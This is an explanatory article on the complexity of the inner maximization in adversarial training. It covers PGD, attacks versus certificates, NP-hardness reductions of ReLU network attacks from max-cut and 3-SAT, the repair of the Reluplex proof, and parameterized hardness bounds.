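# How hard it is to find the worst adversarial perturbation of a neural network

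## What is the inner maximization in adversarial training, and why does its difficulty matter?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Image classifiers are the usual test case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 6.4% after a single adjustment to the pixels that took little computation and was based on the network's gradient.

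*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) still describes adversarial training as the de facto defense against adversarial perturbations. For each training example, the procedure searches for the perturbation that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The search is called the inner maximization. Finding the worst perturbation exactly generally takes a lot of computation, so practitioners run a quick approximate search and hope that it comes close.

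### The objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E ( max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here x is an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the network is. It is usually cross-entropy, which equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The change to the input is δ, and the threat set S contains all the changes the attacker may use. E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data, in practice a finite training set. The inner maximization varies only δ, with θ, x and y fixed, and the outer minimization then adjusts θ.

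The choice of S is a modelling decision. The most common threat set contains every δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε, so no pixel changes by more than ε. The perturbed inputs x + δ then form a box of side 2ε centred on x. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Other work instead limits the ℓ2 norm of δ, which is its ordinary Euclidean length.

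### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization is easy. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score w·x. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x))) falls as the margin grows, so the attacker maximizes the loss by making the margin as low as possible.

A change δ shifts the margin by the sum of the terms y·wⱼ·δⱼ, one for each pixel j. Since the threat set is a box, the attacker can choose each δⱼ without regard to the others. The best choice is δⱼ = −ε·y·sign(wⱼ), which contributes −ε|wⱼ|. Added up, the margin drops by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (the ℓ1 norm). The highest loss in the threat set is therefore exactly

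ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)),

the form that Feng and Paudice use, with c in place of ε. Computing it takes one pass over the weights.

The formula also shows why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight has size 0.05, and ε is 0.1. The margin can then drop by 3.92, which is enough to make a classifier with a margin of 3, or about 95% confidence in the right label, choose the wrong one.

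### ReLU networks and projected gradient descent

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with hidden units that compute max(0, z). Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes z through unchanged. The network is a linear function of its input until a unit switches, which changes the slope. The output is therefore piecewise linear, and a threat set of ordinary size can contain a great many pieces. The direction that raises the loss fastest in one piece may lower it in the next, so the one-pass recipe no longer guarantees anything.

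Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the direction each time. For the ℓ∞ box it goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the box around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, leaving the weights alone.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project back into the box: if a pixel has strayed outside the range from xⱼ − ε to xⱼ + ε, reset it to the nearer end.
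5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the network on the final point.

The method is called "descent" although it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. A single step of size ε from x is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which brought the digit classifier down to 6.4%. FGSM is exact on a linear classifier, because the gradient there is a positive multiple of −y·w and its signs are the optimal ones.

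Mądry and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so a weight update takes roughly 41 times as much computation as in ordinary training on MNIST and 8 times as much on CIFAR-10. They did not restart PGD several times per example during training, reasoning that each example gets a new random start the next time it is used.

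### The highest loss, the yes/no question and the distance

Three closely related problems go under the heading of finding the worst perturbation, and theorems and experiments do not all address the same one.

The objective above calls for the highest loss over the threat set, but security engineers more often want to know whether the threat set contains any adversarial example at all. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) expresses this question through logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. For each wrong class, the problem is to find the lowest value, over the threat set, of the right class's logit minus the wrong class's logit. If all these lowest values are positive, no allowed change fools the network. The remaining version drops the fixed ε and looks for the minimum adversarial distance, which is the distance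 from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

An answer to one of these questions often yields an answer to another. Knowing the minimum adversarial distance answers the yes/no question for every ε. Conversely, if you can answer the yes/no question for any ε, you can find the distance by binary search. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, twenty steps locate it to within about one millionth. For a linear classifier that classifies x correctly, the distance in the ℓ∞ norm is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁.

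The highest loss is a slightly less precise test for adversarial examples than the logit differences. With two classes and cross-entropy, an adversarial example exists when the highest loss exceeds ln 2, the loss at which the right label has probability one half. With k classes, a highest loss below ln 2 still rules out adversarial examples, and one above ln k still proves that one exists. Between those values, we need the logit differences to determine whether one exists.

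### What an attack shows and what a certificate shows

The loss at the point PGD finds cannot exceed the highest loss in the threat set, so an attack gives a lower bound on the maximum. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every point in the set. Interval bound propagation, the such method that needs the least computation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single input and records the lowest and highest value each unit could take.

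A toy network with one input shows how an attack can underestimate the maximum loss while a certified bound overestimates it. The network has two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the loss is their sum, |x|. With an input of 0.5 and ε = 1.5, the attacker may choose any point from −1 to 2, so the true maximum loss is 2, at x = 2. A PGD attack started at −0.2 moves left, because the loss increases in that direction, and stops at −1 with a loss of 1. Interval bound propagation adds the maximum of each unit, 2 and 1, to get a certified bound of 3, although the two units are never active at the same input.

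An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum loss but an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance, because finding an adversarial example at distance r proves that the minimum is at most r. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a certified radius as a proved lower bound on that distance, which holds whether or not any particular attack succeeds.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts adversarial training, which minimizes the lower bound on the worst-case loss, with certified training, which minimizes the upper bound. De Palma reports that adversarially trained networks hold up well against the kind of attack they were trained on, but that verifiers cannot certify them in reasonable time. Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to certify but lose accuracy on unaltered inputs.

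### Why the gap matters

The min-max objective is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the highest loss over the threat set is small, no allowed attack will fool the network. This covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee holds only if the true maximum is small. A small loss under PGD shows only that PGD, with those settings and that starting point, did not find anything worse.

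An attack that misses the worst perturbation is more worrying in training than in a one-off test. The outer minimization lowers the loss on the examples the attack finds, and that loss can fall either because the network becomes robust or because the attack becomes worse at finding perturbations that fool it. The second happened when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large ε. The networks overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

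Their PGD-trained networks did far better, though a stronger search still found more errors. The MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD, the setting used in training, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 50.0% against the 7-step training attack to 45.8% against 20 steps. All of these figures are upper bounds on accuracy against an optimal attacker, and the experiments don't show how far below them the true accuracy lies. Mądry and colleagues were optimistic, mainly because PGD runs from many random starting points ended at similar losses, but they granted that an isolated, much higher maximum could exist.

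### P, NP and what "hard" means

An exact search is possible in principle. A ReLU network with n hidden units has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and within each pattern the yes/no question reduces to linear programming, which can be solved efficiently. With 100 hidden units, however, 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰. Whether some cleverer method can always avoid this exponential growth is a question for complexity theory.

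In complexity theory, a problem is a family of instances. For the problem "Does an adversarial example exist?", an instance consists of a network, an input, its label and a threat set. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. P is the class of yes/no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems where a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time given the right evidence. The adversarial example problem is in NP because the altered input serves as the evidence. We can check it by running the network once to confirm that it misclassifies the altered input, and by confirming that the change lies in the threat set.

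The class coNP is the mirror image of NP and contains problems where a "no" answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. "Is the network robust around this input?" is in coNP because one adversarial example proves that the answer is "no". No known form of proof for a "yes" is both short and available for every robust network, and most theorists doubt that one exists. This generalizes the asymmetry between attacks and certificates.

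Theorists show that a problem is hard with a reduction, a quick procedure that translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. The standard starting point is 3-SAT, which Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) calls the prototypical NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three true/false variables (or their negations) to hold, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies them all. If 3-SAT reduces to questions about ReLU networks, then a fast exact attack would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and therefore for every problem in NP. The term NP-hard also applies to finding the highest loss and the minimum distance,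 even though their answers are numbers rather than yes or no.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) states that finding worst-case perturbations for ReLU networks is NP-hard, and takes this as a sign that fast heuristics such as FGSM and its iterated variants face difficulties.

Such a result rules out a polynomial-time exact attack only if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs in late November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not settle P versus NP, which he considers far out of reach.

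"NP-hard" also doesn't mean "needs exponential time". Many theorists had worked from the assumption that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted that assumption in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. Its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and Fortnow notes that the speed-up does not carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

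"Worst case" has two meanings here. The worst-case perturbation is the most damaging change to a given input of a given network. Worst-case hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds that perturbation for every network and every input. The hard instances might be networks built by hand to encode a logic puzzle, and an NP-hardness proof alone does not establish whether trained networks are among them.

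## Why is finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network NP-hard?

The hardness proofs are reductions. Each turns a known NP-hard problem into a ReLU network in which the worst perturbation of one particular input gives the solution to that problem. The first network below encodes a graph problem and has a very short proof. The second encodes 3-SAT, and a simple formula gives its maximum.

Both use the same threat set. Every coordinate of the clean input is ½, as in a uniformly grey image, and the perturbation has ℓ∞ norm at most ε = ½. The perturbed inputs therefore fill the unit box, where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1.

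### The cut network

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. A cut splits the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Finding the largest cut is NP-hard.

The cut network has one input xᵢ for each vertex i and two hidden units for each edge. Its output is a sum over the edges {i, j}:

g(x) = Σ [ ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) ]

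Each pair computes |xᵢ − xⱼ|, as the earlier toy network computed |x|. Soltanalian (2026) describes this network in a remark in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* and notes that it closely resembles earlier hardness constructions.

At a corner of the box, every input is 0 or 1. The vertices with input 0 form one group, and those with input 1 form the other. Each edge contributes 1 to the output if it connects the two groups and 0 otherwise, so the output equals the size of the cut.

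No point away from the corners does better than every corner. If every input except xᵢ is fixed, the output is a constant plus a sum of V-shaped terms |xᵢ − c|, one for each neighbour of i. This sum is convex, meaning that its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends, so we can move xᵢ to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. We can then do the same for each remaining input until we reach a corner. The maximum over the box is therefore the size of the largest cut.

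For a triangle, the procedure might start at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), where the output is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.4. Moving the first input to 0 raises the output to 1.8, and moving the second to 1 raises it to 2. Moving the third to either 0 or 1 leaves it at 2. This matches the largest cut of a triangle, which has size 2 because no split separates all three pairs.

On a larger graph, this rounding still leads to a corner at least as good as the starting point, but not necessarily to the best one. A graph with n vertices gives a box with 2ⁿ corners, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

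For a target cut size k, the classifier predicts class B when the network's output exceeds k − ½ and class A otherwise. The clean input has output 0, so its class is A. An adversarial example exists exactly when the graph has a cut of size k or more.

### The satisfiability network

Soltanalian's main construction starts from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. A clause is one of the formula's conditions, such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", and each of its three parts is a literal. The network has one input xᵢ for each variable Xᵢ, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The literal Xᵢ has the value xᵢ, and the literal "not Xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ.

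Each clause gets four hidden units. Write ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ for the values of its literals and L for their average. The clause adds this amount to the output:

⅔ [ ReLU(ℓ₁ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₂ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₃ − ½) ] − ReLU(L − ⅓)

When every input is 0 or 1, each true literal adds ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. The last unit subtracts ⅓ if two literals are true and ⅔ if all three are. A satisfied clause therefore contributes ⅓ however many of its literals are true, and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0.

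Let u\* be the smallest number of clauses that any true/false assignment leaves unsatisfied. Soltanalian proves that

max g(x) over the unit box = (m − u\*)/3.

If the formula is satisfiable, u\* is 0 and the maximum is m/3. Otherwise the maximum is at most (m − 1)/3. An algorithm that finds the maximum therefore solves 3-SAT.

As with the cut network, the proof has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. The rounding is simpler here, since each input becomes 1 if it is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Soltanalian adds up the effect of rounding over the whole formula, but the algebra also works for one clause at a time.

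1. Let δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the sum of these distances over the clause's three literals. Since ReLU(z) = (|z| + z)/2, the three literal units together contribute L − D/3.
2. Subtracting ReLU(L − ⅓) turns L into the smaller of L and ⅓. The clause therefore contributes min(L, ⅓) − D/3, which is never more than ⅓.
3. Suppose the clause fails after rounding. Then each of its literals had a value on the false side, and that value is exactly the distance δᵢ. Hence L = D/3, and the contribution is min(D/3, ⅓) − D/3, which is never more than 0.

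So a clause that is true after rounding contributed at most ⅓ before rounding, and a clause that is false after rounding contributed at most 0. At the rounded point, the clauses contribute exactly these amounts. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, so some corner of the box attains the maximum.

Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses each, by trying every assignment and separately maximizing the network with an exact solver. The two answers agreed to within 10⁻¹⁴.

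*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses a variant with two hidden layers in which the output at a corner is the number of satisfied clauses. In this variant too, no point in the box has a higher output than the corner it rounds to.

### Eight clauses on three variables

Three variables allow eight clauses that differ only in which variables are negated. If a formula contains all eight, any assignment makes exactly one clause false, the one whose three literals are all false. So u\* = 1, and the maximum is (8 − 1)/3 = 7/3.

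For example, when all three variables are false, 12 of the 24 literals are true, and they add 12 × ⅓ = 4. Three clauses have two true literals, so each subtracts ⅓, and one clause has three, so it subtracts ⅔. The total subtracted is 5/3, and the output is 4 − 5/3 = 7/3. Changing only the first input from 0 to 0.2 lowers the output to 1.8.

We can replace "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", the only clause that fails when all variables are false, with a second copy of "not X₁ or X₂ or X₃". The new formula still has eight clauses and its network still has 32 hidden units, but setting all variables to false now satisfies every clause. The copied clause adds one true literal and no extra loss, so the output is 13/3 − 5/3 = 8/3.

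At the clean input, both networks output −4/3. A classifier that switches class when the output exceeds 5/2 is therefore robust for the first formula and has an adversarial example for the second. We can check this by trying all eight corners when there are three variables, but 300 variables give about 10⁹⁰ corners.

### The original proof and its repair

The complexity result goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of neural networks. An appendix claims that, given a ReLU network and a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies them all. The claim is correct, but both halves of the proof had errors.

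The hardness proof gives each clause with literals ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ the output 1 − max(0, 1 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)) and requires the clause outputs to add up to the number of clauses. This works if the inputs are 0 or 1. To keep each input x near one of those values, the proof also requires max(0, t − x) + max(0, x − 1 + t) to lie between 0 and t, where t is a tiny number.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. For example, when every input is ½, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, each clause outputs 1, and the constraints hold whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

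Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty part with the requirement |x − ½| − ½ = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Katz and colleagues corrected this half of the proof slightly differently in an extended version of their paper.

The other half is membership in NP, which requires short evidence for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as this evidence, but an input made of real numbers may have endless digits, and they gave no argument that a short one always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the hidden units, which takes one bit per unit. Given the pattern, linear programming can check whether a suitable input exists. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units.

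Sälzer and Lange's extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also closes the original gap. It assumes that all weights, biases and constraints are rational numbers. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with few digits. So if any input meets the constraints, at least one such input is short enough to write down and can serve as evidence after all.

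Having repaired the theorem, Sälzer and Lange looked for the simplest networks that are still hard. A single hidden layer and a single output are enough. For n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m hidden units and computes

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Over the unit box, the output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause has a true literal. In another version, all weights and biases come from just three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number, which may be any rationals. This rules out the hope that hardness depends on a peculiar combination of weights.

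### From the network's output to the loss

Adversarial training maximizes a loss rather than an output. The step from one to the other is short. Take a classifier with two classes, give the correct class a logit of 0, and give the wrong class the logit g(x) − τ, where τ is the threshold. The cross-entropy loss is then

ln(1 + exp(g(x) − τ)).

This rises whenever g(x) rises, so the same perturbation maximizes both. Further classes with constant logits would only add constants inside the logarithm.

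For the eight-clause networks with τ = 5/2, the loss at the clean input is about 0.02, which means 98% confidence in the correct class. The highest loss in the threat set is about 0.78 for the satisfiable formula and 0.61 for the unsatisfiable one. The two classes tie at a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which lies between these values. If τ = m/3 − 1/6 for a formula with m clauses, the highest losses in the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases always differ by at least 1/6, so the two cases remain distinguishable when a computer rounds exponentials and logarithms.

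Sinha and colleagues prove a lemma about the loss itself. When the threat set is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, there exists a θ for which maximizing the loss over the box is NP-hard. They consider whether some allowed perturbation brings the loss to at least a given number b, then rely on the 3-SAT reduction of Katz and colleagues, after suitable scaling of the weights and the box. They credit the result to Katz and colleagues and do not write out a network, so their lemma also needs the repaired reduction.

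The lemma deals with number formats by assuming that a computer can evaluate the network's loss in polynomial time and can quickly check whether the threat set allows a given perturbation.

The lemma's phrase "there exists a θ" makes sense if it means that each formula has its own θ. A single θ with a fixed input and box would be just one instance, which a program could solve quickly by printing the right answer.

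### Adversarial examples in every norm

The constraints in *Reluplex* can be any linear conditions on inputs and outputs. An attacker asks the narrower question of whether some input within distance ε of x gets a different class from x. A special case of a hard problem can be easy, so this question needed its own proof. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers in the ℓ∞ norm, and extends the result to every ℓp norm and to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class.

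The input to be perturbed is again the all-½ input. Their classifier treats each coordinate above ½ as true and every other coordinate as false. It outputs class 1 if the resulting assignment satisfies the formula, except that it always outputs class 0 for the all-½ input. Finding an adversarial example therefore amounts to finding a satisfying assignment.

The classifier does this rounding itself, using steps built from pairs of ReLUs:

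(1/μ) [ ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ) ]

This function is 0 for z up to 0, rises to 1 over a distance μ, and stays at 1. The proof would fail if z could fall strictly between 0 and μ. Marro and Lombardi therefore assume that every input takes the same number of bits and that two different inputs are always at least μ apart. Ordinary image files and 32-bit floating-point numbers meet these conditions, but the set of all rational numbers between 0 and 1 does not. The conditions also put the problem in NP, because an adversarial example can't take more bits than the original input.

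The rounding makes the result easy to extend to other norms. The classifier's output depends only on which side of ½ each coordinate is on, so a small step up or down in every coordinate from the all-½ input can express any assignment. These steps fit inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ½ around that input, even though the ball doesn't reach the corners of the unit box. With 784 inputs, steps of 1/56 are small enough.

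Finding the maximum of the cut network is NP-hard even though its weights are all 1, −1 or 0. The satisfiability network doesn't need any weight larger than 1 either. These two networks are a partial answer to the objection that step functions this steep, each with a slope of 255 for pixel values in steps of 1/255, are unlike anything in a trained network.

### Why a small ε does not help

Real threat sets are much smaller than the unit box, and for any one network the problem often gets easier as ε shrinks. If the box is so small that no hidden unit switches between on and off inside it, the network is linear there, and the one-pass method for linear classifiers finds the worst perturbation exactly.

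The worst perturbation of the satisfiability network becomes easy to find even before that point. If the input is still all ½ and ε is 1/6 or less, the average L is at least ⅓ throughout the box. The last unit of every clause is then never off where it matters, and every corner gives the same output, m(ε − 1/6), so the maximum no longer depends on whether the formula is satisfiable.

But NP-hardness concerns all networks, and for any given ε we can build another network for which the problem is hard again. We replace each input xᵢ by ½ + (xᵢ − ½)/(2ε), which stretches the small box back to the full unit box. The first layer can do this by multiplying its weights by 1/(2ε) and adjusting its biases. With ε = 8/255, the CIFAR-10 setting, the factor is about 16. Shifting the biases moves the construction to any other clean input.

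The cut network stays hard at every ε without any rescaling. Its output depends only on differences between inputs, so shrinking the box shrinks all outputs in proportion, and the maximum becomes 2ε times the size of the largest cut. With ε = 8/255, one extra edge in the cut changes the output by about 0.06 instead of 1, but an exact attack still has to find the largest cut.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verifying networks with one hidden layer and one output is hard on every input set that contains a ball, however small. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer rather than from the shape or size of the input set.

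Part of the reason is visible in networks without biases. Halving every input halves the output, so if such a network has a positive output anywhere, it also has one arbitrarily close to the origin. Deciding whether a positive output exists in a tiny box around the origin is therefore the same problem as deciding whether one exists anywhere.

Froese and colleagues also linked ReLU layers to graph cuts in a different problem, deciding whether a layer ever sends two different inputs to the same output. They took a directed graph and gave each edge one unit that computes the positive part of the difference between two input coordinates. The order of the coordinates by size determines which units are on. Two different inputs share an output exactly when, for some order, the edges whose units are on fail to connect the graph. Deciding whether this can happen is NP-complete, even though each unit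 depends on at most two coordinates.

### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of an NP-complete problem gives a coNP-complete problem, meaning one that is in coNP and to which every problem in coNP reduces. Marro and Lombardi therefore conclude that proving local robustness, which means that a ReLU classifier gives every input within ε of x the same class as x, is coNP-complete.

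The reduction turns a formula into a network that has an adversarial example if the formula is satisfiable and is robust otherwise. If every robust network had a short, easily checked proof of its robustness, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short, easily checked proof that no assignment satisfies it, and NP would equal coNP.

This doesn't prevent short proofs for some networks, but a given method may not find them. On the unsatisfiable eight-clause network, interval bound propagation sets all 24 literal units to their highest value, although a variable and its negation can't both be true, and sets to zero the eight units that are subtracted. The true maximum is 7/3, below the threshold of 5/2, so the network is robust, but the method can't certify this because its upper bound is 8.

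Wurm derives both classifications from the form of the question. An attack exists if there is an input in the threat set that the network misclassifies, while robustness is a claim about every input in the set. A ReLU network with rational weights can be written as a logical formula that uses only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, and whose length is proportional to the size of the network. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding such formulas is in NP when they begin with "there is" and in coNP when they begin with "for every". For networks that run in finite-precision arithmetic, Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete when the specification can refer to individual bits. Most theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than any problem in NP or coNP.

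### Which networks are hard?

All these theorems are worst-case results: unless P = NP, every polynomial-time attack fails on some networks, but it need not fail on most.

Even some of the networks in the proofs have worst perturbations that are easy to find. If a graph's vertices can be split into two groups so that every edge joins one group to the other, the largest cut contains all the edges, and a simple colouring procedure finds it quickly. The worst perturbation of that graph's cut network is easy to compute, even if the network has millions of hidden units. The same is true of a network built from a formula in which no two clauses share a variable, because we can satisfy each clause separately.

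In the same paper, Katz and colleagues gave practical evidence that networks built for real use can be manageable too. They applied their tool to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. The tool proved several properties of these networks, including robustness around certain inputs. Many of the units did not matter for the property being checked, which reduced the search by an order of magnitude or more.

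Marro and Lombardi say explicitly that they chose their networks to make the reduction work, without considering how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings. The same caution applies to their theorem that finding robust weights is even harder than attacking, and to Soltanalian's theorem that the satisfiability network stays hard when random noise disturbs its weights. An average-case result would need assumptions about the data and about how training sets the weights, and the reductions include neither.

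## Does the problem become easier with few inputs, few layers or an approximate answer?

The networks in the hardness proofs have an input for every variable or vertex, and the attack on them has to be exact. A real attacker may control only a few inputs, or may accept a perturbation that is nearly as damaging as the worst one. Having few inputs makes the problem easier up to a point, but accepting an approximate answer mostly doesn't. Even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum output unless P = NP.

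### Listing the linear pieces

Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. With d inputs, the n units in this layer cut the input space into O(n^d) pieces, meaning at most a constant times n^d when d is fixed. Within each piece, the second layer receives linear functions of the input, so its units also switch along hyperplanes and can cut the piece into O(n^d) smaller ones. Each later hidden layer can do the same, so a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, has O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) pieces.

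This gives an exact attack, in which we list the pieces, solve a linear program in each one for the highest output inside the threat set, and keep the best answer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that does this layer by layer, storing each piece as a list of inequalities together with the linear function on it.

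A network with 2 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 pieces, which a laptop can handle easily. With 10 inputs, the bound n^d is 10²⁰. The exact maximum for a single hidden layer is lower, about 1.9 × 10¹³ pieces, but a computer that solved a million linear programs per second would still need more than seven months to check them all. A second hidden layer of the same size raises the bound n^((ℓ−1)d) to 10⁴⁰.

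### Does the exponent have to grow with the number of inputs?

An algorithm that took 2^d × n² steps would also be exponential in d, but it would need only about ten million steps for 100 units and 10 inputs. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time bounded by a function of d, however fast-growing, times a fixed power of the instance's size.

Froese and colleagues gave some reason to hope for such an algorithm in 2024, when they found one for a related problem, deciding whether a ReLU layer ever sends two different inputs to the same output. It takes about (d+1)^d steps times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs, so for a fixed d the running time grows only polynomially with the number of units.

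The 2026 paper shows that there is probably no fixed-parameter algorithm for finding the maximum output. Its proof starts from a graph problem called multicoloured clique. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge. Each vertex in the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex of each colour. Trying every combination can take about |V|^k steps, where |V| is the number of vertices. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for finding cliques, with the clique size as the parameter. Most theorists believe that finding cliques has no such algorithm.

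The reduction has to keep the number of inputs small, which the 3-SAT networks don't do. Froese and colleagues give the network one input per colour and number the vertices so that no two pairs have the same sum. The output adds up two sorts of narrow spikes, each of height 1 and built from three ReLU units:

- For each colour, there is a spike wherever that colour's input equals the number of one of its vertices.
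- For each pair of colours, there is a spike wherever their two inputs add up to the sum for an edge between those colours.

The maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the graph has the clique, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. Take three vertices of different colours, numbered 1, 2 and 4. If all three edges exist, the input (1, 2, 4) activates three vertex spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6. Deleting the edge between vertices 1 and 2 removes the spike at 1 + 2 = 3, and the maximum drops to 5.

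Froese and colleagues also derived a sharper bound from the 2^(cn) assumption about 3-SAT, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm finds cliques in time f(k)·|V|^(o(k)), where o(k) is anything that grows more slowly than k. Since the network has one input per colour, the same limit applies to the network problem, with d in place of k. Enumeration is then essentially optimal. The exponent cannot be reduced from d to √d, though the paper leaves open whether it can be reduced by a constant factor, say to d/2.

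That version of the paper is dated September 3, 2026, shortly before OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. The theorem is still valid, but its premise is false, so it no longer rules anything out. The refutation doesn't provide a faster attack either, because the speed-up doesn't automatically carry over to cliques. The W[1]-hardness result still holds, since its proof doesn't use the hypothesis. If theorists are right about cliques, it implies that no fixed exponent works for every d. But an exponent of √d is no longer ruled out. For 100 units and 10 inputs, that would mean about two million steps instead of 10²⁰.

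### Few layers, or very many

The problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and the clique network shows that it is W[1]-hard in that case too. It remains W[1]-hard even when, as in that network, each hidden unit has only a constant number of non-zero weights and their size grows at most polynomially.

The problem gets harder with more layers. Each added layer makes it hard for the next class in the series W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, which theorists believe are increasingly difficult. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited.

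The network's single input encodes many choices as the digits of one number. In base 100, for example, 170,342 has the digits 17, 3 and 42. One hidden layer reads off the first digit and subtracts its contribution, the next layer reads off the second digit, and so on. The remaining layers then treat the digits as separate inputs and check whether they satisfy a logical formula. This requires an input with many digits, so it doesn't apply to a single 8-bit pixel, where an attacker can try all 256 possible values.

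### Counting only the units that can switch

Image classifiers have too many inputs for any bound based on d to be useful. A small threat set can also limit the search, because many units can't switch on or off inside it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort the units into those that are always on, always off or could be either. The last group are called unstable neurons.

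Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂ + b), both inputs are ½ and ε is 0.1. Then x₁ − x₂ + b ranges from b − 0.2 to b + 0.2. If b = 0.5, the unit is always on, and we can replace it with the linear function x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. If b = 0.1, the unit is unstable because the range includes both negative and positive values.

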